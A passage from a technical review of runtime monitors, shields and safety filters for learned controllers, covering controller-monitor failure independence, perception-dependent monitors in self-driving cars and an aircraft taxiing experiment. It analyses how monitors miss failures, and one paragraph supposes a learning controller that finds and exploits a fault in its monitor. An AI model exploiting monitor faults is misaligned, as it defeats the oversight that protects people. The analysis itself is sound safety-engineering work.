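The violations after a sudden switch-off suggest that an agent can learn to rely on its shield. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this more systematically in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, varying the safety layer, the learning algorithm and the use of penalties, with 10 random seeds for each combination. They then tested every agent with and without its safety layer. The safety layers were switching and barrier filters of the kinds used on continuous machines, not shields from a finite model.

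In the experiments, agents sometimes came to depend on the safety layer. The clearest case was two-dimensional docking with a layer that simulated its fallback. Agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked successfully in 92 percent of tests with the layer on and 34 percent with it off. With a penalty, the figures were 73 and 46 percent. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with the layer on or off. Whether dependence developed also varied between random seeds.

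With a safe set computed in advance, the success rates look much better, but they hide a problem. These are the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, a popular algorithm that learns from its current policy's own actions:

| Training | Success with layer | Success without layer | Steps that broke a safety rule, without layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No layer, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
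| Layer, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Layer, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Layer, agent learns from the corrected command | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The agents trained with a layer and no penalty could still dock without the layer, but they broke a safety rule, such as the speed limit, in about two thirds of their steps. A penalty of 0.001 points per intervention, compared with 1 point for docking, almost eliminated these violations.

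The bottom row conflicts with the advice to credit the reward to the action the machine carried out. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the constant corrections kept PPO from exploring alternatives. The retraining experiment on Neural Simplex also counts against the advice, because networks that learned from the fallback's commands never became safe by themselves. But on the pendulum, an algorithm that can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose did well with corrected commands, so the advice may hold for such algorithms.

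An agent's dependence on the safety layer matters less if the layer will always be on. A dependent agent still needs more interventions, and each one relies on the layer working. If the agent trains in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage, the designer can also train it without a layer. Hamilton and colleagues found that training with only a penalty for violations was the most consistent method overall. When the agent has to be safe during training, they recommend a safety layer with a penalty for interventions.

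There is reason to be wary of claims that safety layers speed up learning. When researchers tried to replicate published comparisons, they found that some studies had given the protected agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

### Does a safety layer reduce final performance?

In theory, a safety filter need not reduce an agent's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The paper proves that an agent trained and operated with this filter can do as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules.

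The filter passes every safe action through unchanged, so the agent can still carry out any safe policy. It replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions, so making such proposals doesn't let the agent do anything a safe policy could not. The proof assumes that the agent starts in the safe set and that the filter and environment do not change over time. It doesn't require the agent to avoid unsafe proposals, so the agent may still depend on the filter.

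In practice, filters can let some violations through. Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and the fallback for a simulated robot car. A filter that simulated the fallback until the car stopped allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that relied on a network's estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter.

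The theorem compares the agent only with other policies that never break the rules, so it is consistent with the earlier example in which a threshold of zero forced the drone to fly around the buildings. The strict rule caused that detour, and a better filter for the same rule would not have removed it. A filter can also reduce performance if its safe set is smaller than necessary, because it may block the best safe route.

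### Larger models

Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, though many real applications need more. To avoid analysing all 10¹² states of Pac-Man together, Jansen and colleagues computed each state's risk separately, ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within 10 steps, and calculated the danger from each ghost by itself. This left many models of about a million states each. Treating the ghosts separately works only if they move independently.

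Rules about motion make a model grow quickly. A car may need to limit its speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). On a grid of positions, speed depends on the last two positions, acceleration on the last three and jerk on the last four. With 100 possible positions, a straightforward shield for jerk has to cover 100⁴, or 100 million, sequences.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) presents two ways to reduce the computation a shield needs. The first is to store only three past positions for a jerk limit, because the fourth position is the one the car is about to enter. This cuts the number of sequences to a million, and the paper proves that storing fewer positions would not be enough in general. The second is to solve the limits in order. Any sequence that breaks the speed limit is already unsafe, so the computation can discard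 it before considering acceleration, then discard those that break the acceleration limit before considering jerk. Both methods substantially reduced the computation in the paper's tests.

### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee requires a correct model of the environment. For a worst-case shield, the model must include every outcome that can happen. For a probabilistic shield, it must also give accurate probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows for errors in the probabilities by giving each a range and assuming the worst value in it.

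Shields differ in how they respond when the environment departs from the model. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, because no strategy could have prepared for it. After one such observation, the shield permits every action, so engineers who use this design should treat any such observation as a fault and trigger a fallback.

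The rule also has to be complete. A drone whose shield keeps it out of every cell marked as a building can still hit one that nobody marked or that the vision system missed. A rule that only forbids collisions also allows the drone to stay on the ground forever. Designers can prevent some of these failures by adding rules, such as never letting the battery run too low to reach the destination. Ensuring that the drone eventually arrives is harder, because at any given moment it might still get there without the shield's help.

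Finally, the agent must always have a safe action. If it starts outside the safe set, no shield can meet the rule, and the designers have to relax it, for example by accepting a small probability of failure. The agent can also leave the safe set during operation, because of a modelling error or a risk that the shield allowed. For this case, Könighofer and colleagues suggest either making a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or taking the least risky action available. Either may prevent an accident, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

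## How much protection independence gives, in numbers

Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 difficult situations, and its monitor misses 1 mistake in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a mistake gets through once in a million difficult situations.

The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the controller has failed)

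The simple product uses the monitor's average failure rate for the last factor, but that average may not apply in the unusual situations where the controller has just failed. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) quote the statistician William Kruskal's advice on this, "Do not multiply lightly," in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

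The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same requirements, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions agree on. The method's reliability estimates assumed that versions written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

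Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

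Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

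About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared ones were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, accounted for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the requirements.

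The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, call the main result robust and replicated, and advise engineers not to assume independence between machine-learning components either.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents came from five systems and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake.

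Several versions can still be better than one. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

### Why hard cases defeat both

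Separate teams make the same mistakes because some cases are harder than others for everybody. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended an earlier model of this by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a component developed in the way A was fails on case x, and define θ_B(x) in the same way for B. On any one case, the chance that both fail is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaged over all cases, this gives

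P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

P_A and P_B are the two average failure rates. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and zero if there is no such tendency.

Say that 1 percent of cases are hard. The controller and the monitor each fail on 1 in 10,000 easy cases and 1 in 10 hard ones:

- Each fails on 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011 of all cases, or 1.1 in 1,000.
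- The product of the two rates is about 1.2 in a million.
- Both fail on 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001 of all cases, or 100 in a million.

Joint failures are therefore about 83 times as common as the product of the two failure rates would predict. About 91 percent of the controller's failures happen in hard cases, where the monitor misses 1 in 10. The monitor is still useful, since it prevents about 10 of every 11 accidents, but an engineer who trusted the product would expect it to prevent all but 1 in 900.

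The covariance can also be negative. If the monitor's hard cases were a different 1 percent from the controller's, both would fail on only about 0.2 cases in a million, fewer than if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to build the monitor differently from the controller, and Littlewood and Miller showed that diverse development methods can reduce joint failures. But Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no way to claim a negative covariance with high confidence for a particular system. Measuring the covariance directly seems as hard as testing the whole system.

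### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply probabilities without knowing the covariance. Their work came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and might have had no design faults.

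Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use. They ignore random hardware breakdowns, which engineers can estimate separately. Let p_A be the chance that the complex component A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the chance that the simple component B is not perfect. Then:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
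3. This equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B.
4. A fault somewhere in B does not affect whether A fails on this demand, so the first factor is just p_A.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Step 4 works because it uses "B is imperfect", which is a property of B as a whole and does not depend on which demand comes next. It would not work with "B fails on this demand", because such a demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail on it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn contains every demand the system could meet, and the other every program that B's developers might have written. Drawing a faulty program from the second urn does not change the odds of drawing a hard demand from the first.

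The bound assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which is very pessimistic. It can still be much lower than the failure rate of two ordinary components. The table uses the controller from the earlier example:

| Monitor | Cases per million in which the system fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1,099 |
| Fails on the same hard cases as the controller | 100 |
| Has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect | At most 11 |
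| Fails independently, at the same rate as the controller | 1.2 |

The figure of 11 failures per million is an average that reflects the engineers' uncertainty about the monitor. There is a 99 percent chance that the monitor never fails, and a 1 percent chance that it has a fault that may make it useless. A long run without accidents is therefore more likely than the average suggests. A steady rate of 11 failures per million would give about a 90 percent chance of getting through 10,000 cases safely, but here the chance is at least 99 percent. The drawback is that any design fault would affect the whole fleet, because every copy of the monitor has the same design.

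Step 4 needs more care if the controller learns while the monitor is running. A controller that earns more reward when an unsafe action gets through could discover a fault in the monitor and exploit it. It would then fail more often than it would in tests with a perfect monitor, so the p_A from those tests would be too low. Training the controller without that monitor would avoid this problem.

### When doubts about the two are linked

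In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be correlated, as Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge. For example, if the complex component fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and begin to doubt the simple component too.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the developers understood the requirements:

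| | p_A | p_B | p_A × p_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood (90%) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 in a million |
| Misunderstood (10%) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 in a million |
| Average | 0.00109 | 0.0109 | 100 in a million |

Multiplying the two averages gives only about 12 in a million, because it doesn't account for both values being high in the same scenario.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by assigning a probability C to problems common to both components and assuming that the system always fails in those cases. The bound becomes approximately C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, the lowest figure that British nuclear assessors are advised to accept for common-cause faults. With P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the system fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands. Making P_B ten times smaller only reduces this to 1.1 in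 100,000, because C now makes up almost all of the total. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this could be a reason to distrust claims of extremely high reliability.

Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative that needs no estimate of C or of the correlation. The assessor claims an upper bound for each component, states a level of doubt about each claim, then multiplies the bounds and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000, and 95 percent confident that p_B is below 1 in 100, can be at least 90 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10 million demands. This works because the product of p_A and p_B can exceed 1 in 10 million only if at least one claim is wrong.

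The remaining 10 percent of doubt matters a great deal, though. If both claims are wrong together, nothing the assessor has said rules out a system that always fails. The bound on the average chance of failure is therefore about 5 percent, which is useless. It improves if the assessor is certain of some upper limits. With p_A certainly below 1 in 1,000 and p_B certainly below 1 in 10, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula gives about 5 in a million. (Their paper prints 10 in a million, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

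Zhao and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that tests provide little evidence of perfection. A million tests without a failure could mean that the monitor is perfect, or that it fails once in a billion demands. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests would not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore require only "quasi-perfection", a failure rate below some tiny threshold ε. A reactor protection system that expects 100 demands in its lifetime could use a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which gives it a 99 percent chance of never failing. The bound is then

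P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the chance that the monitor is not quasi-perfect.

Testing does increase confidence in quasi-perfection, but slowly. In one of their examples, ε is 1 in a million and the assessor starts with strong evidence that the monitor is perfect:

| Tests without failure | Upper bound on chance that monitor is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
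| 1,000 | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 10 million | About 1 in a million |

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much weaker starting point, loosely based on the 6 of 27 student programs that never failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. After 100,000 successful tests, the bound had fallen only from 78 to 74 percent. Most of the confidence in a monitor therefore has to come from evidence other than testing, such as a proof.

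### When false interventions dominate the risk

So far a monitor could only help. But a monitor can also cause harm by stepping in when the controller's action was safe. Littlewood and Rushby include both kinds of error in a formula for the total risk per hour:

risk ≤ c₁(M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂(M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

The first part covers missed failures. F_A is how often the controller fails, P_B1 is the chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures, and c₁ is the cost of an accident. The second part covers false interventions. P_B2 is the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes false interventions, F_B2 is how often a monitor with such a fault intervenes falsely, and c₂ is the cost of each false intervention. M₁ and M₂ cover anything that the controller and monitor share, such as sensors.

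The safety layer can miss a failure only when the controller fails, which is rare, but it can intervene falsely at any time, even if the controller never makes a mistake.

Suppose the controller fails once in 10,000 hours and an accident costs 1,000 units. The monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes it miss failures. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that causes false interventions, in which case there is one every 100 hours. If controller and monitor share nothing, the expected costs per 1,000 hours are:

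| Cost of one false intervention | Missed failures | False interventions | Total | Total without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 10 units | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 units | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 | 100 |

In the second row, false interventions already account for about 90 percent of the remaining risk, though the monitor is still well worth having. In the last row, where a false intervention is as bad as an accident, the monitor does slightly more harm than good, and catching more failures would hardly change this.

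Even a fault-free monitor will intervene unnecessarily if its safe set is smaller than the true one. If this happened once every 10 hours with the same controller, the monitor would be worthwhile only if each false intervention caused a loss of less than about 1 unit, or a thousandth of the loss from an accident. Slowing a warehouse robot might meet that condition, but full braking on a motorway might not.

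Reducing false interventions can increase missed failures. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer in charge was sending correct commands to move fuel, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels and could produce a warning, but the aircraft's warning system discarded it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel-control computers had more sensor data and could determine fuel levels more accurately. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended that the separate computer always be able to trigger the warning.

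### What simplicity and verification contribute

A simple monitor can still have faults. None of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment was much longer than 1,000 lines, yet 21 of the 27 failed at least once. Simplicity helps mainly by making a complete proof of correctness feasible. It also tends to make the monitor's task different from the controller's. For example, a monitor that checks how fuel is distributed between the tanks does not need to work out which pumps to run.

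Verification makes a low p_B believable because a correct proof covers every case within its assumptions, while a test covers only one. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for carefully verified software. They admit that nobody has experience in estimating such probabilities, so these figures are expert judgement, not measurements.

If a monitor is too complex for anyone to claim it may be perfect, p_B is effectively 1 and the bound is no lower than the controller's own failure rate. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers again need the covariance.

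A monitor can check its requirement perfectly and still cause harm if the requirement is wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor designed to detect faults in the aircraft's data connections treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays during the recovery.

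Littlewood and Rushby argue that the chance of such a mismatch does not belong in p_B. An implausible reading is a good sign of a data fault in normal flight but a poor one in a stall, so the accuracy of this sign varies from case to case. This brings back the problem of hard cases, because a stall is also when pilots most need their instruments. They recommend using the safety argument for the whole aircraft to decide what to monitor, since the requirements for individual components often contain the mistakes. For Flight 903, they conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and suggest alternatives such as a fault-tolerant data connection or checksums that reveal corrupted data directly.

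## Monitors that depend on the same sensors or on learned perception

Every proof described so far assumes that the monitor has the true state of the machine and its surroundings, or at least a set of states that includes it. A self-driving car's monitor usually gets pedestrians' positions from a trained neural network that interprets camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses).

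Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two models that such a system uses. The domain model describes how things move, such as how hard the car can brake and how fast people walk. Engineers can write it down and verify it. The local model, built by learned perception, describes what is around the car at this moment. If the local model is wrong, a monitor can approve a fatal command even when its domain model is perfect.

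### How a missed pedestrian gets past the monitor

The car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 m/s. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and its monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. A pedestrian is standing in its lane, 60 metres ahead.

1. The camera and lidar data both contain her, but the network reports no object there.
2. The car's list of objects therefore has no entry for her. The nearest object on it is a parked lorry 200 metres away.
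3. The planner finds nothing in the way and proposes to hold the speed.
4. The monitor calculates that the car needs 42 metres, 40 to stop and 2 for the distance it covers before the next check. It compares this with the 200 metres to the lorry and approves.
5. The same thing happens at every check for the next second. By then she is 40 metres away, and the last chance to stop in time passes.
6. At 25 metres the network finally reports her. The monitor brakes fully, and the car hits her at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12 m/s, or about 27 mph.

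When a missed object causes the planner to fail, the chance that the monitor also fails is close to 1. The miss is a common-cause failure. The monitor's calculations were correct, and a machine-checked proof of its software would still be valid, so further work on its code would not make such a miss less likely.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that several published safety functions rely on the same local model as the driving system. These include Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field, which keep a car from creating unsafe situations, and REDriver, which checks the car's planned path against Chinese traffic laws. The problem may be harder to avoid in newer designs where one learned model both predicts the future and scores possible actions. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that shared representations and training data create common-mode failure in such designs.

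Perception can also give a monitor wrong information about an object that the sensors have detected. In the Tempe crash, the pedestrian's label kept changing partly because Uber's software prioritized first one sensor and then another. A second monitor that used the same predicted paths would have had no basis for braking early.

### Separate sensors and simpler questions

An obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors and perception software. Radar, for example, still works when low sun blinds a camera. A cheaper version changes only the software and keeps the same sensors, so a dirty lens can still affect both the monitor and the controller.

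Two local models will sometimes disagree, and a monitor that brakes at every disagreement will cause many false interventions. Merging the models avoids this but can add new faults, as it did in Tempe. Some scenes are also hard for any perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included the case in which a pedestrian ended up under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. They add that such cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers deal with more of them.

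The monitor can also have an easier perception task than the planner. The planner has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, and even detect which way a person is looking, to predict where they will go. The monitor could detect only that something is there and surround it with a "safety box" that the car must not enter.

The box has to be large because the monitor can't identify what is inside it. A car at 20 m/s takes 4 seconds to stop. In that time a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 metres, while a cyclist at 6 m/s covers 24. A monitor that can't distinguish them must allow 24 metres for both, which would make many city streets impassable. A box also doesn't help with a red light. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the simpler local model would be more trustworthy, but think credible assurance of this is difficult to provide.

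They also suggest a different way to combine perception systems, which uses the local model to predict what the sensors should report next and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Most systems instead work from sensor data to objects. A large prediction error counts as a "surprise" and triggers slower, more careful analysis. If a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears, the system might infer that something is blocking the view, such as a white lorry against clouds, and slow down. An obstacle missing from the model could also cause a surprise if the sensor data differ enough from the prediction. The assurance for the learned parts would still be weak.

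### Emergency braking and narrow operating conditions

A monitor with a narrow enough task can avoid learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of automatic emergency braking with a simple radar and conventional control software. They consider strong assurance feasible for a limited set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. They call such a set a micro-ODD, after "operational design domain" (ODD), the industry's term for the conditions a system is meant to handle.

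Such a guard is crude and may brake for a harmless object, or brake hard when slowing slightly a few seconds earlier would have been enough. Either way, the car behind may run into the braking car. The guard also leaves most kinds of accident uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

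A car has only a few last-second responses to an emergency, mainly braking and swerving, so a guard may not need to understand the cause to choose one. It still has to detect the emergency, though. A guard that relies on a forward radar can't respond to a car approaching from the side, however simple the right response would be.

The proposed remedy is a set of guards, each designed for its own conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a highway guard might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow down gently. A selector detects the current conditions and turns on the matching guard.

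The selector then becomes critical, because a wrong choice can switch off the guard that the car needs. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby expected the selector to require machine learning, but for a task simple enough that careful training and testing might suffice. In their 2025 revision, they consider a selector without AI conceivable. Even a perfect selector can't help in conditions for which nobody has built a guard.

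Sometimes engineers can change the task instead. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need sophisticated perception to find pedestrians and other traffic, but it can only go where there is a track.

### Layers that end in conventional engineering

Nuclear power stations combine crude and sophisticated protection in layers. The normal control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system corrects the plant when it drifts, and a separate shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. The limitation system does not need the same level of proof as the shutdown system, because its job is to make expensive shutdowns rarer.

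Bloomfield and Rushby propose equipping a car with a learned driving system, a learned safety system with different perception, and conventional emergency braking. In their example, the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. Emergency braking would treat it as an unknown obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The safety system also detects an unknown object, but changes lanes well before emergency braking would activate.

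They compare several arrangements by how much assurance each can support:

| Arrangement | Assurance |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning, no guard | None |
| Verified guard that uses the planner's local model | None overall, because the local model may be wrong |
| Verified guard with its own learned perception | None overall, unless the two local models are cross-checked |
| Verified guard, with two different perception systems feeding one local model | Weak |
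| Any of these with a conventional backup guard | Strong, for the hazards the backup covers |

The last row's condition matters most. If the backup only prevents forward collisions, protection against a sideways collision still depends on the learned layers. The layers also constrain each other, so engineers have to design them together. For example, the driving system may have to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brakes. Conventional sensors can also give false readings, which have contributed to aircraft accidents.

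### The taxiing experiment

Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, tested a layered monitor on an aircraft that used a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the design. The network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images. Three monitors independently estimated how far the aircraft was from the line:

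- The preferred monitor used satellite navigation (GPS), adding up measured velocity to track the aircraft's position.
- A computer-vision monitor found the line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
- An inertial monitor added up measured accelerations. The system used it only when the other two were unavailable, starting from their last good estimate.

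The inertial monitor is a poor long-term substitute because its position error grows with the square of time. A constant acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² puts the position estimate off by 1 metre after 10 seconds and 9 metres after 30.

A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then issued a command for normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. To avoid needless stops, the "slow" command shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate.

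The team trained the network badly to provoke errors. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 4 p.m. Another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many errors the monitors caught or how many needless stops they made, so the experiment shows that the design can work, but not how reliably or how much time it loses.

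DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports a related exercise that combined work by Collins, Boeing, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT Inc. on a small test aircraft. When something obscured the camera feed, the safety system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The system also steered around an obstacle when one appeared. DARPA gives no rates for these either.

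The lighting that caused the network's errors could not affect GPS or the inertial sensors, which is good evidence for giving monitors separate sensors. But a monitor can check the aircraft's position with GPS and a runway database, without a camera, because the centreline doesn't move. GPS can't detect a person on the runway, so the result applies much better to vehicles with fixed boundaries than to cars in traffic. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer calls perception a strength of neural networks but the hardest application to verify. The networks he considers ready for highly critical uses take a few simple sensor readings and no images.

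The Collins design also had a confidence monitor, which checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. Similar detectors are common, but Yang, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that they are of limited use for monitoring safety. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, a 2022 paper on runtime monitors, found that a monitor can be very good at detecting unusual inputs and still give a false impression of safety. A network may misread an ordinary image or handle an unusual one correctly. Collins used its confidence monitor mainly to decide when the aircraft could recover from a slow or halt command. The monitor's mistakes matter less in that role because the position monitors keep running.

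### Guarantees when the monitor is unsure

A monitor that can't know the exact state can still allow only commands that are safe in every possible state, as the shield by Carr and colleagues did on grid tasks. Wan and colleagues write this rule as

A_common(C) = ⋂ A_viable(x), over every state x in C

Here C is the set of states that the monitor can't rule out, and A_viable(x) contains the commands that are safe in state x. Better sensors shrink C and so allow more commands. If no command is safe in every state in C, the fallback takes over.

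They also prove a limit on what any monitor can do. Suppose a parked van may or may not be hiding a child. Driving on at full speed is safe only if there is no child. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows it when there is a child, β the chance that it refuses when there is none, and δ how much the sensor data differ between the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then

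α + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor's decision depends only on its data, so its chance of allowing the command can differ by at most δ between the two cases. If the van hides the child completely, δ is 0, and a monitor that wrongly allows the command 1 percent of the time must refuse it at least 99 percent of the time when the road is clear. With δ at 0.9, it could refuse it as little as 9 percent of the time when the road is clear. The car can still pass the van safely by slowing enough to be able to stop whether or not the child is there.

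Other methods assume a limit on the perception error and require safety for every error within it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes barrier filters of this kind. If an object's estimated distance may be wrong by 2 metres, the filter treats the object as 2 metres closer. This works when an object's position is slightly wrong, but it doesn't help the pedestrian in the earlier example, who has no entry on the list for the filter to adjust.

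### Bounds fitted to data

For a trained network, the limit usually has to come from data, most often through conformal prediction, which uses errors or scores from examples held back from training. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains the method for a learned filter that accepts actions with low scores. Suppose engineers score 999 unsafe actions and set the threshold at the tenth lowest score. If the next unsafe action comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the lowest ten, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is at most 1 percent. That chance is an average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that accepts unsafe actions more often.

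*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a bound on estimation error to enlarge obstacles and proves that the true state stays safe for a whole period with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires the bound to cover the errors at all checked times together. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) also seeks a guarantee for the whole mission, because small risks at each moment add up, as they do with probabilistic shields.

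The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts during operation and limits the average error rate over time. This is useful when conditions drift, but it doesn't limit errors over short periods. At ten checks per second, a 17-minute drive has about 10,000 checks, so an average error rate of 1 percent allows about 100 errors, which could all occur within ten seconds.

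### Whether the bounds hold on new data

All of the fixed bounds assume that new cases are statistically similar to the calibration data. Suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres on dry days. A bound of 0.78 metres then covers 95 percent of them. If rain doubles the spread, the same bound fails in 33 percent of cases instead of 5. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that guarantees calibrated in one environment may not hold in another, and develops a method that allows for such shifts. Doubling the bound would restore 95 percent coverage in the rain, but the bound would also be twice as wide on dry days, and a larger shift would still push coverage below 95 percent.

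The Collins experiment is consistent with this concern, since a network trained on morning images became unsafe in the afternoon. But the experiment did not test a conformal bound, so it can't show how often one would fail.

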